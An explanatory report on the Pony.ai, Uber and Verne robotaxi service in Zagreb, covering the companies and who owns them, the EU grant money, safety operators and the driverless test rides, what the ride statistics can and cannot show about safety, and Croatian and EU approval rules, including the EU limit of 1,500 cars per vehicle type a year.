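# Chinese self-driving technology in Europe: the Pony.ai, Uber and Verne robotaxi service in Zagreb

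## The companies, the car and the basic terms

Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, has had a paid robotaxi service since April 2026. The cars are electric SUVs made by the Chinese state-owned carmaker BAIC, and software from Pony.ai, another Chinese company, drives them. Verne, a Croatian company, owns and runs the fleet. The third partner is Uber, the American ride-hailing platform. Its role is to offer the rides to its own customers, in addition to Verne's app. The partners announced the project in March 2026 as Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. Two months earlier, the European Commission had proposed a law that would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers a security risk, and Chinese technology in cars was already contested.

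### Robotaxis, Level 4 and the person in the car

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying or invited passengers while software does the driving. Engineers sort automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, and it needs no human as a fallback. Outside those limits, such as on streets it has not been prepared for or in weather it cannot handle, a Level 4 car does not drive itself. No company sells a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere.

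Without a human to take over, the car has to handle its own breakdowns. According to Pony.ai's annual report for 2025, published in Hong Kong as an *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026), the system switches to a "degraded safe mode" and drives to a safe place if something fails during normal driving. If the fault is too serious for that, the car should at least stop in its lane without hitting anything. Both emergency modes run on backup sensors and computers that are physically separate from the main ones. A car stopped in its lane still blocks traffic, and even a fully working system may not be able to handle some situations, such as a closed road. In these cases, remote assistance staff who watch the car can advise it to take another route or pull over. The company says they cannot steer or brake it themselves.

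Level 4 describes what a driving system can do, so a Level 4 car may still carry a safety operator, a trained person who can take over from the system. When companies start in a new city, they usually have an operator on board, and regulators often require one. A ride is driverless only when there is no safety operator in the car, even in the passenger seat.

Company figures often don't separate driving with a safety driver from driving without one. Pony.ai reported more than 65 million kilometres of autonomous driving by the end of March 2026, but it defines that figure to include both. The total is a fair measure of experience but a poor measure of how far the cars have driven without a safety driver.

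### Pony.ai, Uber and Verne

Pony.ai develops driving systems, and other companies build the cars. James Peng, its chief executive, and Tiancheng Lou, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2016, and it has had an arm in California from the start. Its head office is in Guangzhou, in southern China, and a large majority of its 1,669 employees work in China. The parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq in New York since November 2024 and in Hong Kong since November 2025. By the end of March 2026, the company was running more than 1,400 robotaxis and held permits for driverless service in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

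The founders control the company. Peng has 13.8% of the shares but 51.6% of the votes, because each of his shares carries ten votes, and Lou has another 18.1% of the votes. Toyota, the largest outside shareholder, has 9.8% of the shares but only 3.6% of the votes. It also has a joint venture with Pony.ai to put driverless robotaxis on Chinese roads. HongShan, a venture capital firm, is the only other shareholder above 5%.

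Pony.ai is not a state company, and no government is among its large shareholders. It is still within the Chinese government's reach, because much of its business runs through Chinese subsidiaries. Pony.ai also warns investors in its annual report that all its senior executives live in China for a significant part of the time.

Uber brings customers and buys its robotaxi driving technology from several suppliers at once. When it signed with Pony.ai in May 2025, it was already working with WeRide, another Chinese developer, in the Gulf and had announced a European deal with a third, Momenta, according to Gulf News' *Chinese robotaxis now coming to Uber app in the Middle East*. In March 2026, the month of the Zagreb deal, Uber and the American chipmaker Nvidia announced robotaxi plans for 28 cities across North America, Europe, Australia and Asia, Parodi (2026) reported for Reuters in *Uber,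 Autonomous Mobility Firms to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxis*. If a government shut out one supplier, Uber would have others.

Verne's history helps to explain why a Croatian company runs Chinese cars. Mate Rimac, the Croatian maker of electric sports cars, founded it with two colleagues from his Rimac Group: Marko Pejković, now Verne's chief executive, and Adriano Mudri, who designed Rimac's Nevera. They unveiled the company in June 2024 with a car of its own design. The Israeli company Mobileye was to supply the driving system (Mobileye, 2024). The car was a two-seat hatchback, since most taxi rides carry one or two people, and Verne planned to start in Zagreb in 2026, as the Italian news agency ANSA reported.

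Verne kept its planned date but changed the car and the driving system. Its joint announcement with Pony.ai and Uber on 26 March 2026 mentioned neither the two-seater nor Mobileye. In it, Verne described its business as "the operational layer for autonomous mobility", which covers owning the fleet, running the service and obtaining permission from European regulators. This is a narrower role than Verne first planned, but even under that plan the driving system would have come from outside the EU.

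### The Arcfox Alpha T5 and its maker

The car in Zagreb is the Arcfox Alpha T5, a mid-size family SUV also sold to ordinary buyers in China without the robotaxi equipment. Gabriella (2024) reports in *Pony.ai, BAIC BJEV to co-develop L4 Robotaxi based on ARCFOX αT5* that Pony.ai and BAIC BJEV, the electric-car arm of the BAIC group, agreed in November 2024 to develop a robotaxi from it. The robotaxi is one of three models that carry Pony.ai's seventh-generation (Gen-7) driving system; the others are a Toyota and a car from the Guangzhou carmaker GAC. By January 2026 more than 600 Alpha T5 robotaxis had left the production line, and the two companies planned to take the model to Europe and the Middle East, as they announced in *Pony.ai and BAIC BJEV Deepen Strategic Partnership to Accelerate Robotaxi Development* (2026).

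A Gen-7 car has nine lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), 14 cameras and four radars. The software combines their signals into a picture of the car's surroundings, predicts where each pedestrian and vehicle is likely to go, and picks a path and a speed. Pony.ai trains the software largely in simulation, where it can repeat rare events, such as a child running into the road, far more often than they occur in traffic. The company says it needs about two weeks to adapt the system to a new city, which covers the engineering but not the permits. The onboard computer uses Nvidia processors, so the system depends on an American supplier.

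BAIC BJEV makes the car, though accounts of the service variously credit BAIC Motor, BAIC Group and Arcfox, which is only a brand. BJEV is a subsidiary of BAIC BluePark New Energy Technology, which is listed in Shanghai. BluePark owns the Arcfox brand, according to China Daily's *ARCFOX 77° concept signals bold new design era for Chinese EVs* (2025), and presents the Alpha T5 as one of its own models in its annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026). BluePark's controlling shareholder is BAIC Group. The state-assets commission of the Beijing city government, which holds the city's stakes in companies, controls BAIC Group.

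Neither BJEV nor BluePark is wholly owned by its controlling shareholder. Yicai Global's *China's BAIC BluePark Plans Name Change to Focus on NEV Business* reports that BJEV has minority shareholders, most of them other BAIC companies. BluePark also has outside investors. In March 2024, BAIC Group controlled about 38.70% of BluePark's votes, which was enough to control the company because its other shares were spread among many holders.

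BAIC Motor is a separate company with its own listing in Hong Kong. BAIC Group controls both it and BluePark, so BAIC Motor is BluePark's sister company, not its parent. The mix-up likely arose because BAIC Motor did directly control BluePark for a time. On 15 March 2024 BAIC Group signed an agreement to hand its BluePark votes to BAIC Motor, as BAIC BluePark disclosed in its *关于控股股东签署《股份托管协议》暨权益变动的提示性公告* (2024). The arrangement ended on 28 March 2025 and the votes went back to BAIC Group, according to BAIC BluePark's *关于控股股东解除股份托管暨权益变动的提示性公告* (2025). BAIC Motor also builds some of the cars that BJEV sells, which probably added to the confusion. By the time of the Zagreb deal, BAIC Motor no longer controlled BluePark, and "BAIC Group" was correct only as the name of the parent at the top of the corporate chain.

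The confusion makes little difference to the question of state influence, since both routes lead to the same city commission. It could matter in law, because a restriction has to name a company or define a group of companies.

BluePark also sells very little abroad. In 2025, about 30 million yuan, or around 0.1%, of its roughly 26.2 billion yuan in revenue from its main business came from outside mainland China.

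### The 2025 agreement between Uber and Pony.ai

On 6 May 2025, Uber and Pony.ai announced in *PONY AI Inc. and Uber Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Autonomous Mobility* (2025) that they would put Pony.ai's robotaxis on Uber's platform. They planned to start in "a key market in the Middle East", rather than Zagreb, before the end of that year and expand to other countries later. Uber might offer a Pony.ai car to customers who requested a suitable trip in its app. The cars would have a safety operator on board during the pilot phase but not after the full commercial launch. The companies did not give the city, the number of cars or the price.

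By March 2026 the partnership between Uber and Pony.ai had produced little in the Gulf. Uber began offering robotaxis in Dubai in December 2025, but Pony.ai's competitor WeRide supplied them and a specialist driver was on board, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA launches pilot autonomous robotaxi service*. Pony.ai meanwhile worked with local partners in the region. It had a plan with Dubai's transport authority, and it began road tests in Doha with Mowasalat, Qatar's largest transport company, according to the companies' announcement, *PONY AI Inc. and Mowasalat Deploy Robotaxi on Public Roads in Doha* (2025). Passengers later booked paid rides in Doha through Mowasalat's Karwa app, according to Pony.ai's *Pony.ai Highlights Progress of Doha Robotaxi Commercial Operations at AEMOB Forum* (2026).

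Uber customers in the Gulf had probably not ridden in a Pony.ai car by then, though this evidence doesn't prove it. Pony.ai's April 2026 annual report lists the signing of the Uber partnership among its milestones, but no Middle Eastern launch with Uber. In August 2026, when the two companies extended their European plans, they were still planning a Middle Eastern deployment, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai and Uber plan to deploy more than 2,000 robo-taxis*. The partnership was supposed to begin in the Gulf in 2025, but its first service seems to have been in Croatia in 2026, with Verne as a third partner. This is a reason for caution about the fleet sizes and dates the companies announce for other cities.

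### Dependence and security

The Zagreb deal raised two separate questions in Europe. People often confuse them, but answering "no" to one doesn't settle the other.

One question is whether Europe should depend on foreign driving software. The system that drives a robotaxi is harder to replace than a part like a headlamp, which an operator can buy from many suppliers. If the software supplier pulled out, raised its fees or stopped sending updates, the operator could be left with a fleet of ordinary SUVs that can't drive themselves. The same worry would apply to an American system, and would have applied to Mobileye's. The counterargument is that foreign systems exist now, and a European city that waits for a European one may wait a long time.

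The other question is whether such cars are a security risk. They carry many cameras through city streets, exchange data with computers elsewhere and run software that someone outside the car can change. The risk depends on who can access the data and controls, and whether a foreign government could order a supplier to use that access. Ownership only partly answers this. The city of Beijing controls BAIC, which makes the car, while Pony.ai's two founders control their company. A rule against state-owned suppliers would therefore apply to BAIC but not to Pony.ai, even though Pony.ai's software drives the car. A rule against suppliers exposed to a foreign government's orders could cover both.

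Much of the European security debate is about Chinese connected cars in general, including those that people buy and drive themselves. Evidence about those cars may well be relevant to the Zagreb service, but it does not show that anything has gone wrong there.

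## The Zagreb service, from the March 2026 agreement to driverless test rides

### The agreement of 26 March 2026

Under the March agreement, Pony.ai supplies the driving system and Uber brings in customers. Verne owns and runs the fleet, seeks approval from regulators, and coordinates the use of the cars across its own app and Uber's, according to the companies' joint announcement.

Pony.ai calls this the joint deployment model, in which a partner buys and runs the cars and Pony.ai earns money from vehicle sales and technology fees. Much of the commercial risk in Zagreb therefore falls on Verne, which still owns the cars if they stand idle. Verne would also lose its only running service if a regulator refused permission, whereas Pony.ai and Uber operate in many other cities.

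The companies did not say how many cars they would bring to Zagreb, only that they aimed for "thousands of robotaxis over the next few years" across all their markets. They had already begun testing on the city's roads, and paid rides started 13 days later.

Uber also said that it "intends to invest in Verne", without naming a sum, a stake or a date. It seems to have done so by October, when Verne's chief executive, Pejković, listed Uber among the company's existing investors, along with the South Korean carmaker Kia and the Saudi investment fund (Mrazović, *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, 2026, for the Croatian news agency Hina). Pejković said these investors were ready to put more into a much larger funding round to pay for expansion to other cities, but he did not say how much Uber had invested. The size of the stake matters because Uber buys driving technology from several companies, and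 a large shareholder could influence which of them Verne uses next.

### Why Verne launched with a Chinese car

Verne's two-seater has no steering wheel or pedals. At its unveiling in June 2024, the car failed to respond to Rimac's commands, according to a photo caption in Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026). Verne carried on with it, and in February 2025 Glas Slavonije reported that the company was still building a factory for autonomous cars at Lučko, just outside Zagreb, with the property developer VGP, and expected the first vehicles in 2026. Verne must have switched to the Arcfox, or at least announced the switch, within the following 13 months.

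The law is one reason the two-seater is not on the road. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that no rules yet allow such a car to operate. For now, Verne's cars must have a steering wheel, pedals and the other equipment a driver needs, even when nobody will use them.

This explains why Verne needed a conventional car, but not why it took a Chinese one. In principle, Verne could have put its earlier supplier Mobileye's system in a conventional car. The partners did not explain the switch in their announcements of March, April and September 2026.

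Verne probably chose Pony.ai over Mobileye because Pony.ai had a finished product. BAIC was already building the Alpha T5 robotaxi, and Pony.ai was running driverless services in China. Verne had publicly promised to launch in 2026 and had no car of its own that could meet that deadline. "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did," Pejković said on the first day of paid rides, in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). This explanation is an inference, and Mobileye's price, its readiness or a disagreement between the companies could also have played a part.

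Cindrić also said that Verne will buy in its driving system rather than develop one, because he expects all such systems to be more or less the same in the foreseeable future. Verne would rather work on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films.

If he is right, dependence on Pony.ai is a smaller problem than it looks, since Verne could switch to another supplier. Verne has already changed supplier once, which gives this argument some support, but it did so before it had a fleet in service, and it ended up with a different car as well as a different driving system. Replacing Pony.ai now would probably mean replacing the Arcfox cars or refitting them with other sensors and computers, and then testing everything again. A market full of similar systems would help Verne more in negotiating its next contract than in changing the system in the cars it already owns.

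Verne still wants to run the two-seater. In April it said it would "eventually" deploy the car, according to Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026), and in October Cindrić said work on it was continuing. Neither account gives a date or names a company that would supply the driving system.

### The €89.7 million from the EU recovery plan

Verne received public money for the two-seater and will probably have to repay most or all of it. The money came through Croatia's National Recovery and Resilience Plan, which distributes the country's share of the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. SAFU, the Croatian agency that handles contracts for EU-funded projects, paid Verne an advance of €89.7 million in July 2023.

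Three years later, Verne had accounted for little of the advance. By the end of August 2026, SAFU had accepted €17.1 million of costs as eligible, according to Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (2026). The grant paid for only part of those costs, so they covered €8.77 million of the advance. Verne still had to show eligible spending for the remaining amount, about €81 million.

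The project ended on 30 August, and Verne had 30 days to file its final claim. At that point SAFU was still assessing three goals, as Glas Slavonije reported:

- 50,000 free vouchers for disabled people to travel in fully autonomous vehicles
- the production of autonomous electric cars adapted to disabled passengers
- the specialised infrastructure to run them

Verne said the authorities had already confirmed other results, namely the prototypes, their testing and the adoption of Croatian rules on autonomous driving.

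Verne filed on the last day, 29 September, and accounts differ on how much it would have to repay. The public broadcaster reported that Verne would return the whole €89.7 million, since it had not asked for any more money and SAFU interpreted this as an obligation to repay everything (HRT's *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026)). According to the headline of Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova*, Verne had claimed no new costs and SAFU would now decide how much it must repay. Two weeks later Pejković told Mrazović that SAFU was still assessing the work and that Verne was ready to return the full amount if necessary.

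SAFU had explained in August that a company must return any part of an advance that it cannot justify with eligible costs. If Verne claimed no new costs, it has to return about €81 million whatever SAFU thinks of the results. Only the remaining €8.77 million would depend on the agency's final assessment.

Pejković says that no EU money paid for the Zagreb service, which runs on Chinese technology. He says Verne spent the grant only on the two-seater, and that private investors, who have put in more than €150 million, paid for the service. SAFU's published figures aren't detailed enough to check this. The two projects overlap in at least one respect, since Verne counts the new Croatian rules on autonomous driving among the results of the funded project, and those rules presumably apply to the Arcfox cars too.

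### Paid rides with a safety operator

The public could book and pay for rides in the Verne app from 8 April 2026. The service ran every day from 7:00 to 21:00 and covered about 90 square kilometres of the wider city centre, as well as the airport. Passengers chose their pick-up and drop-off points within this area, and the system planned the route.

A safety operator was in the car on every ride. Pony.ai didn't mention this in its launch announcement, which described the service as "Pony.ai-powered robotaxi rides". Someone who read only that announcement could easily have thought that Zagreb had driverless taxis in April. Verne did mention the operators, Tech.eu reported, and said it wanted to remove them as soon as regulators and its own safety standards allowed.

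Uber added the cars to its app on 19 August. When customers request an ordinary UberX or Comfort ride, the app may offer them a self-driving car if one is available, with details of the vehicle and instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026). Customers cannot specifically request a robotaxi. Matanović (2026), in *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*, described the same procedure and added that a licensed operator still sat at the wheel.

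This step benefits Verne mainly by increasing demand. People who would never install a separate app for a few robotaxis may already have Uber on their phones. The service also depends less on enthusiasts, since some passengers will now get a robotaxi without specifically requesting one.

The companies have published little about how the service works. *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (Popa, 2026) pointed out that they gave neither the fleet size nor a date for removing the operator at the Uber launch. Their announcements of March, April and September contain no fares or waiting times. Without these figures, it is hard to judge whether the robotaxis compete with ordinary taxis or are mainly a novelty.

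### Driverless test rides from 10 September

On 10 September 2026 Verne and Pony.ai began carrying passengers with no safety operator in the car. The rides follow a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters in Buzin, a business district in southern Zagreb, and Franjo Tuđman Airport. Croatia allowed the rides under its national rules. Verne's staff monitor the cars remotely.

Reports conflict on who can take these rides. Popa (2026) wrote in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* that passengers book them through the Uber app. But in their announcement, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), the companies referred to "invited passengers" and "test rides". They also wrote that Uber offers access through its platform, but in a sentence about how the three partners divide the work in general. That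 sentence may have led to the mistake.

Two Croatian reports from the same day, Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* and Matanović's (2026) *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*, confirm that the rides were not yet commercial and that the public could not book them in either app at this stage. In November, Pony.ai still described the rides as a trial for invited passengers. Someone who books a robotaxi through Uber in Zagreb therefore gets a car with an operator in it.

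Journalists who tried the driverless car in October found that Verne had removed the front passenger seat, so no operator could sit there either, and had installed a large screen that shows the route and offers entertainment. The car does not start until all the doors are closed and the passenger has fastened the seat belt. It can reach 130 km/h but stays at or below 80 km/h during the tests, so it does not take the bypass to the airport. It uses the road towards Velika Gorica and approaches past the old terminal, as Vitas described in *FOTO/VIDEO*.

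Both journalists were impressed. Mrazović reported that the car obeyed the signs, coped with junctions and pedestrian crossings and never braked sharply. Vitas called the car's behaviour flawless after riding in the rain, which is a harder test because water can obscure lane markings and interfere with sensors. Their accounts are useful descriptions of a normal ride but weak evidence of safety, because Verne hosted the rides and chose the route. Almost any system ready for passengers should also manage a short trip without trouble.

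Zagreb's first driverless passenger rides came more than five months after the companies announced that they were already testing there. Pejković told Vitas that Pony.ai had designed the technology for Chinese cities, where traffic law and driving habits are very different, and that adapting it had taken some time. Cindrić said the work included mapping every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track. Pony.ai claims it can adapt its system to a new city in about two weeks. The Zagreb timeline doesn't contradict this, because some of the time went on permits and safety checks, but a city that wants driverless taxis should still plan for months.

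The driverless area appears to have grown little, if at all, since September. The companies said at the start that they would extend it over the next few months to the whole paid-service zone. In mid-October the extension was still a plan, and the journalists rode between Buzin and the airport, as the first passengers had. Pony.ai reported no extension in its results of 18 November. Verne now intends to open more than 100 kilometres of driverless routes across Zagreb, at first only for its own employees, and to offer driverless rides to the public in 2027 with 30 cars.

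### Rides, kilometres and safety

The service covered more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand rides between 8 April and 31 October 2026, according to Pony.ai's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That is an average of at least 966 kilometres a day over 207 days.

The real average is probably higher, because Pony.ai and Verne had already given the same totals in the September announcement, "more than 200,000 kilometers" and "several thousand customer rides". If the cars had passed 200,000 kilometres by 10 September, they had been covering about 1,290 kilometres a day. At that pace they would have reached roughly 267,000 by the end of October, which is still "more than 200,000". The November figure therefore doesn't show whether the service grew after Uber joined.

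Verne told Mrazović that it had provided more than 5,000 rides by mid-October. That is about 27 rides a day over the 188 days to 12 October, or two an hour for the whole fleet during opening hours, which is small for a service in a capital city.

The daily distance also gives a rough idea of the fleet's size. A city taxi can easily cover 100 to 200 kilometres in a 14-hour day, so five to 13 cars could cover the distances that Pony.ai and Verne reported. The fleet could be larger if many cars stand idle, but the plan for 30 cars in 2027 suggests that Verne has fewer than that now.

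The 200,000 kilometres and 5,000 rides average out to 40 kilometres a ride, which is far too long for a zone of 90 square kilometres. Even if every customer had travelled the full 22 kilometres between Buzin and the airport, the rides would add up to only 110,000 kilometres. The cars must therefore have driven much of the distance without customers, on the way to pick someone up or perhaps in testing. The companies' total, which they call kilometres "in operations", includes this driving.

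These figures are very weak evidence about safety, even if we assume that the cars covered 200,000 kilometres without a crash that injured someone. By a statistical rule of thumb, when no event has occurred over some distance, the true rate could still be as high as three events over that distance, at the 95% confidence level. For Zagreb, that means one injury crash every 67,000 kilometres, whereas human drivers in western Europe typically cover well over a million kilometres for each injury crash. A perfect record in Zagreb would therefore be compatible with a system that is much more dangerous than a human driver or much safer.

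Verne would need to drive three million kilometres without an injury crash to show, with the same confidence, that the cars injure someone less than once in a million kilometres. At the 2026 pace this would take six to nine years, though a larger fleet would cover the distance sooner.

The September total is also hard to interpret because almost all of the distance was driven before the driverless passenger rides began, when there was normally a safety operator in the car who could prevent a crash. How often operators took over, and what would have happened if they had not, would be a better measure of the driving system than distance. Pony.ai and Verne did not report take-overs or crashes in the September announcement, nor did Pony.ai in its third-quarter results. The omission is not evidence of serious incidents or of a clean record. The companies did publish an average passenger rating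 of 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that people enjoy the rides, but passengers cannot account for near-accidents that they did not notice.

Most of the evidence about the system comes from China. By September, Pony.ai had driven more than 100 million kilometres worldwide, including over 40 million without a safety operator, and the BAIC model used in Zagreb now carries paying passengers without a driver in China too. These distances are long enough for outsiders to detect even fairly rare kinds of crash, provided they can see the crash data.

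Pony.ai's insurance costs offer an indirect look at those data. According to the company's third-quarter results, insuring one of its newest robotaxis after the latest renewal cost about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate claims, so this is better evidence than a company's praise for its own system. But premiums also depend on what the policy covers and how many cars the customer insures, and these premiums reflect crashes in Chinese cities. Zagreb has trams, different road rules and different driving habits, and the service there has yet to show how well a record from one country carries over to another.

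### Is it "Europe's first"?

The companies have twice claimed a European first, and each claim depends on its qualifiers. In April they called the service Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. "Commercial" here means members of the public can book and pay for a ride. "Robotaxi" means the car takes passengers between places they choose, unlike a shuttle on a fixed route. The claim did not include driverless operation, since every car had an operator.

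The driverless robotaxi test rides in September were claimed to be Europe's first with passengers on public roads. This time the cars had no operator, but the rides were not open to the paying public. By mid-November, Verne and Pony.ai had not announced any rides in Zagreb that were both paid and driverless. Verne plans to offer them in 2027.

Zagreb was not the first place in Europe where a vehicle moved without a driver in it, which is why the word "robotaxi" matters. Tech.eu lists several companies that had already put such vehicles on European roads, though none of the vehicles is a taxi in the ordinary sense. The French company EasyMile was the first to offer a fully driverless Level 4 shuttle, a 12-seat vehicle for places such as business parks and campuses, and has also run shuttles on public roads in Germany and France. Einride, a Swedish company, sent an electric freight vehicle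 across a European border in September 2025 with nobody on board. Vay in Germany and Elmo in Estonia deliver rental cars with no one inside, but a person drives them remotely until the customer takes the wheel.

The April claim seems to hold on a fair reading of its terms. The September claim is narrower and harder to check, because a company can carry a few invited passengers without attracting much attention. Matanović was careful to attribute it to the companies. Pejković went too far in October, when he told Vitas that Verne was the first in the world to actively test such a vehicle. He may have meant this particular version of the car, but the claim is wrong if he meant driverless taxis, since Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already runs them in American cities, and Verne's supplier does so in China.

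## Croatian permission and the EU limit of 1,500 driverless cars a year

A driverless taxi in Europe needs one permission for the car and another for the service, usually from different authorities. The manufacturer seeks type approval for the car, which certifies that the model meets the technical rules on brakes, steering, crash protection and, in this case, the driving system. Once an authority has approved the model, the manufacturer can sell every car that matches it. To run the service, an operator such as Verne needs a licence under national law, and often the city's consent too.

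A test permit lets a developer drive cars on public roads before any authority has approved them for sale, normally only on certain roads and often with a safety operator. A company that announces "permission" to drive in a city may therefore not be allowed to sell rides there.

### What Croatian law allows

Croatia prepared its rules for driverless taxis in 2024, when Verne still planned to use its own two-seater. The government sent them to parliament in two final bills that October and November. The enacted wording may differ in places from the bills.

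The bill on road transport, the Croatian government's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu* (2024), creates a licence for carrying passengers in fully automated vehicles. The transport ministry issues it. Besides a good reputation, sound finances and no tax debts, the applicant needs:

- a base in Croatia and at least one suitable car of its own, registered for public transport
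- the local authority's approval for driverless traffic in the area
- proof that the car meets the vehicle approval rules
- enough operators, in the cars or working remotely, for the size of the fleet
- a ministry report that the service meets the conditions, based on a test with a sample car in real traffic.

The cars may pick up and drop off passengers only within the area named in the licence. Passengers order rides through an app that shows them the maximum price and the planned route in advance.

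The second bill, the Croatian government's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (2024), deals with conduct on the road. Local authorities decide where driverless cars may go, with the interior ministry's consent. An owner whose car leaves the approved area without the transport ministry's permission faces a fine of €10,000 to €132,000, and a repeat offender also temporarily loses the car.

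Croatian law requires remote operators to hold a driving licence and a professional certificate, and to work from within Croatia. They may not drive the car themselves. Verne therefore couldn't use operators in a control room in Guangzhou. The location requirement applies only to operators, so it doesn't stop an engineer abroad from preparing a software update.

The car's owner, which in Zagreb is Verne, is liable for traffic offences unless someone else caused them. The government gives the example of a fault in the driving system that the software's maker was responsible for maintaining, in which case the maker would pay the fine.

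The owner must also keep driving data for 30 days after events such as a crash, an operator's intervention or an unexpected turn. Video from a triggered event recorder must be kept for 90 days. The interior ministry can demand the driving data, but the bill doesn't require the owner to store any of it in Croatia. Ivan Račan, a member of parliament, objected that it was unclear how the data would be protected from misuse. The government replied that EU vehicle rules already determine what the owner stores and for how long, and that data protection law covers personal information.

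Under the bill's strongest sanction, if a driverless car causes an incident that seriously endangers safety, without an operator having intervened, the interior ministry must temporarily ban that type of vehicle until the fault is fixed. The owner can challenge the ban only in court. Verne runs a single model, so one such incident could take all its driverless cars off the road and stop the whole Zagreb service.

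### Who approved the Zagreb rides

It is not publicly clear which office approved them. When the paid service began in April, Verne credited its close work with regulators, according to Croatia Week's *First commercial robotaxi service in Europe launches in Croatia* (2026). Under the bills, the transport ministry would issue the licence, and the city of Zagreb would set the area with the interior ministry's consent. The airport is in the neighbouring town of Velika Gorica, so the driverless route presumably also needed approval from that town or the transport ministry.

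The legal basis for the rides may also have changed between April and September. Under the Croatian definition, an operator inside a fully automated car does not drive it. The safety operators on the paid rides sit at the wheel and can take over, so they may legally be taxi drivers using a very capable assistance system. The September rides, with invited passengers and nobody at the wheel, look more like the testing that comes before the new licence. If these two inferences are right, Verne still has to obtain that licence before it can sell driverless rides in 2027.

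### Why the permission stops at the border

A Croatian licence covers a named area in Croatia, and no EU rule obliges Slovenia or Austria to honour it. The European Commission deliberately preserved each country's right to regulate driverless cars in traffic and in local transport services in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), its rules for approving driving systems. Even a car with full EU approval would need a new permission to operate in Ljubljana.

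Approval of the car itself is somewhat easier to use in other EU countries. Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, a country can waive some EU requirements for a small series or for individual cars if it sets alternatives of its own. Such an approval is valid only in the country that granted it, but other countries must accept the car unless they have reasonable grounds to think the alternative requirements are not equivalent to their own (European Union, 2024). For a small series, a country that does not respond within two months of a formal request is treated as having accepted the approval.

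The Zagreb cars presumably have a national approval of one of these kinds. Another country could still have grounds to refuse them, for instance if it has stricter requirements for driving systems.

### The EU-wide route and its limit

A manufacturer that wants one approval for the whole EU has to use Regulation 2022/1426. It covers driving within a predefined area, which includes robotaxis, driving on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking, where the car parks itself. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the Commission defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The evidence includes the company's safety management documents, tests in set traffic scenarios, and reports on how the cars perform once in use.

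A national authority carries out the checks. In Germany, this is the KBA, the federal motor transport authority, which can issue EU approvals for Level 4 cars in small series, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

The limit of 1,500 comes from Regulation 2018/858, which covers the approval of whole vehicles. A driverless car needs this approval as well as approval of its driving system, and the EU has so far written whole-vehicle requirements for robotaxis only for small series. The annex on *Small series and end-of-series limits* (2020) lets companies register, sell or put into service no more than 1,500 passenger cars of "one type of vehicle" a year in the EU. When the Commission revised the table of limits in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022), it kept that figure and gave driverless buses and lorries the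 same allowance.

The limit therefore applies to each type of vehicle, each year, across the whole EU, not to each manufacturer or to all driverless cars combined. The UK Government also interprets it this way. In this legal sense, a type is roughly a model and can include several versions.

Pony.ai's partners could register up to 4,500 cars a year if all three models that carry its current driving system had EU approval. But operators don't get their own allowances, so if Verne and a company in Spain both bought the Alpha T5 under the same EU approval, they would share one allowance of 1,500 cars a year.

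The Commission amended the rules in 2026, but not for robotaxis. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March, describes lifting the limit as "possible and appropriate", starting with valet parking. It adds detailed requirements for these systems, including a top speed of 30 km/h. According to a UK Government memorandum on the proposal, a related change to the whole-vehicle rules would let manufacturers put valet parking in mass-produced cars.

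Valet parking was the easier case because the cars move slowly in a confined space. New international steering and braking rules also let cars that can switch between human and automated driving meet the ordinary EU requirements.

The Commission is well behind its own schedule for robotaxis. In 2022 it planned to adopt requirements by July 2024 for driverless vehicles in unlimited numbers. In its presentation *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), ending the small-series scheme was still a goal, with parking systems first. The March 2026 regulation gives no date for robotaxis.

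### What the limit would mean for 2,000 cars

Pony.ai wants more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. Suppose it needs exactly 2,000, all of them Alpha T5s, and the model gets EU small-series approval. Operators could register 1,500 in the first calendar year and the other 500 from 1 January of the next, so the limit would delay the last 500 by less than a year. If the partners took two years to build up the fleet anyway, and registered no more than 1,500 cars in either year, the limit would not delay them.

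Cars for Britain don't count towards the EU limit. If 500 of the 2,000 went there, the other 1,500 would fit within one year's limit. If fewer went, some of the rest would have to wait until the next year. Britain has its own small-series limit of 1,500 per type, which a few hundred cars would not reach. Splitting the 2,000 evenly between two models would also avoid a wait, even if all of them stayed in the EU.

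The limit matters much more for a mass market. Registering 10,000 cars of one model would take seven calendar years. A manufacturer would also have to recover the cost of adapting the model to European rules from at most 1,500 cars a year, which makes each car more expensive.

National approvals are, in principle, a way around the limit. Regulation 2018/858 sets no annual maximum for approvals of individual cars, but each car needs its own application and other countries can object.

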